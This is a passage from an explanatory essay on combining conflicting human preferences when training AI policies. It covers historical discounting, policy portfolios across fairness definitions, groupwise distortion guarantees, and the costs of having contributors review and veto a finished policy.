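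In the example of work and play, both weights start at 1, and playing once before working forever is the best plan, with a value of 3.20. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. The agent now compares:

- working from now on: 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70
- playing once more, then working: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68

It goes to work, as planned. The same method solves the two hotel owners' problem. Alice's weight doubles relative to Bob's every year, and after two years the weighted sum favours expanding, which was the plan with the highest total.

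The drawback is that impatient contributors lose their influence. After ten days, the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work. A contributor who cared only about play might endorse this plan on the first day and reject it on the eleventh. Pitis acknowledges that full consistency makes the first day's preferences permanently decisive.

Pitis therefore proposes *historical discounting*, in which the agent gradually forgets the accumulated weights and moves back towards the current ones. In one example, preferences change over the first ten steps so that occasional play becomes more valuable. An agent that remembers everything plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. With a memory factor of 0.98, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. This policy is worth 3.198 by the same standards, and it also suits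 later decision-makers.

This repair deals only with patience. The company still has to know everyone's discount factor, and choosing how fast to forget is a decision about whose preferences count.

### Keeping several policies

Instead of looking for one policy, a company could also build a *portfolio*, a small set of policies from which somebody later chooses. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) build portfolios for decision-makers who haven't settled on a definition of fairness. They consider a family of averages indexed by a number p, which gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the worst-off person's result at minus infinity. If one policy is worth 6 to both Dana and Eli and another is worth 10 to Dana and 3 to Eli, the second has the higher ordinary average, but the first has the higher geometric mean and minimum.

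A portfolio with an approximation factor of 0.9 contains, for every p in the range, a policy that achieves at least 90% of the best possible score. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards. In their experiments, no portfolio needed more than ten policies.

| Problem | One policy | Two | Three | Largest portfolio |
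| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid after a natural disaster | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 (5 policies) |
| Health workers' phone calls | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 (7 policies) |
| Taxi routes | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (10 policies) |

The researchers attribute irregularities in the taxi results to randomness in training. For the phone calls, the seven policies required solving 69 optimisation problems. Another method solved only seven and still reached 0.99.

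But someone still has to choose a policy from these portfolios, which is the hardest part. The phone calls come from a health programme for mothers and children in India, where staff can call only a limited number of people each week. To run a policy that favours older women alongside one that favours less educated women, they would have to split the same hours between them. And even a portfolio that covers every definition of fairness may contain no policy that a given contributor accepts.

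The worst-off version has a further problem when rewards come from comparisons, which reveal only differences in value. Suppose a refund is worth 3 to one group and 0 to another, and a repair is worth 1 to both. The repair is better for the worst-off group. Adding 5 to all of the second group's values changes none of its choices, but it makes the refund better for the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this ambiguity. The max-quantile rule compares ranks instead of rewards, so adding a constant to a group's values doesn't affect it.

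#### Different policies for different groups

A chatbot with information about its users can give different groups different replies. If half the users want one reply and half want another, a shared lottery satisfies each person half the time, while a model that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. Its method trains one policy that takes the user's groups into account and matches the best possible distortion bound within every group at once.

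This is harder than training one model per group because groups overlap. With ten groups, there are up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, too many to train a model for each. Brodkey and colleagues keep a lottery for each group and combine the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but covering a group that makes up 1% of users takes about fifty times as many comparisons in total as covering one that makes up half.

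In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under the new method, against 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The best single lottery for that group would have improved on the new method by 8% and on Nash learning by 28%. Coffee is a favourable case, since one person's drink doesn't affect anyone else's. The guarantee also covers a group's average, so individual members may still dislike what they get. A user who belongs to two groups receives a blend of two lotteries, which is itself a small composite policy that neither group would necessarily choose.

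Separate policies don't help when people must share a decision. A warehouse inspector can be in only one place at a time, and a company may need one standard for dangerous requests. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety as areas where a broadly accepted answer may matter more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues note the concern that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. In customer service, the annotators who disagree are also not the customers who receive the replies, so knowing which group a customer belongs to doesn't tell the company whether to follow A, B or C.

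### Showing contributors the finished policy

The most direct remedy is to train the policy, show contributors what it does and ask whether they accept it. This could catch problems that the earlier methods don't measure. A, B and C would see a chat in which the agent granted all three remedies, and they could say whether they would fire an employee for that or consider it slightly too generous. Contributors might approve one policy even if they would all prefer another, so the company would have to show them at least two.

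Contributors can read only a limited number of a policy's chats, so they may miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one chat out of 100, a contributor who reads 20 random chats has an 18% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, they must read about 300 chats, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. If the fault appears in one chat out of 1,000, the same 95% chance requires reading about 3,000 chats, which takes 100 hours.

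Contributors can divide the chats among themselves if any of them would recognise the fault from a single chat. A hundred people could cover 3,000 chats by reading 30 each. This works badly for conflicts between chats, such as a lenient reply to one complaint and a harsh reply to a similar one, because the same person has to see both. A thousand kinds of complaint form 499,500 pairs. Someone who reads 30 chats sees at most 435 pairs, so a hundred people would cover less than 9% of them. The company would do better to select chats to which several separate judgments applied, such as those with several possible remedies, and add a random sample to catch problems it didn't expect.

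A remedy of this kind also has to define what counts as rejection. If each of a thousand contributors could veto a policy, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the policy would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving. A proportional veto, which lets a group strike out a share of the candidates roughly in proportion to its size, is more practical. With ten candidate policies and a thousand contributors, any 101 people who agreed could strike one out. If the ten candidates came from a portfolio, contributors could vote on behaviour they had seen, but they would have time to read only part of each policy's behaviour.
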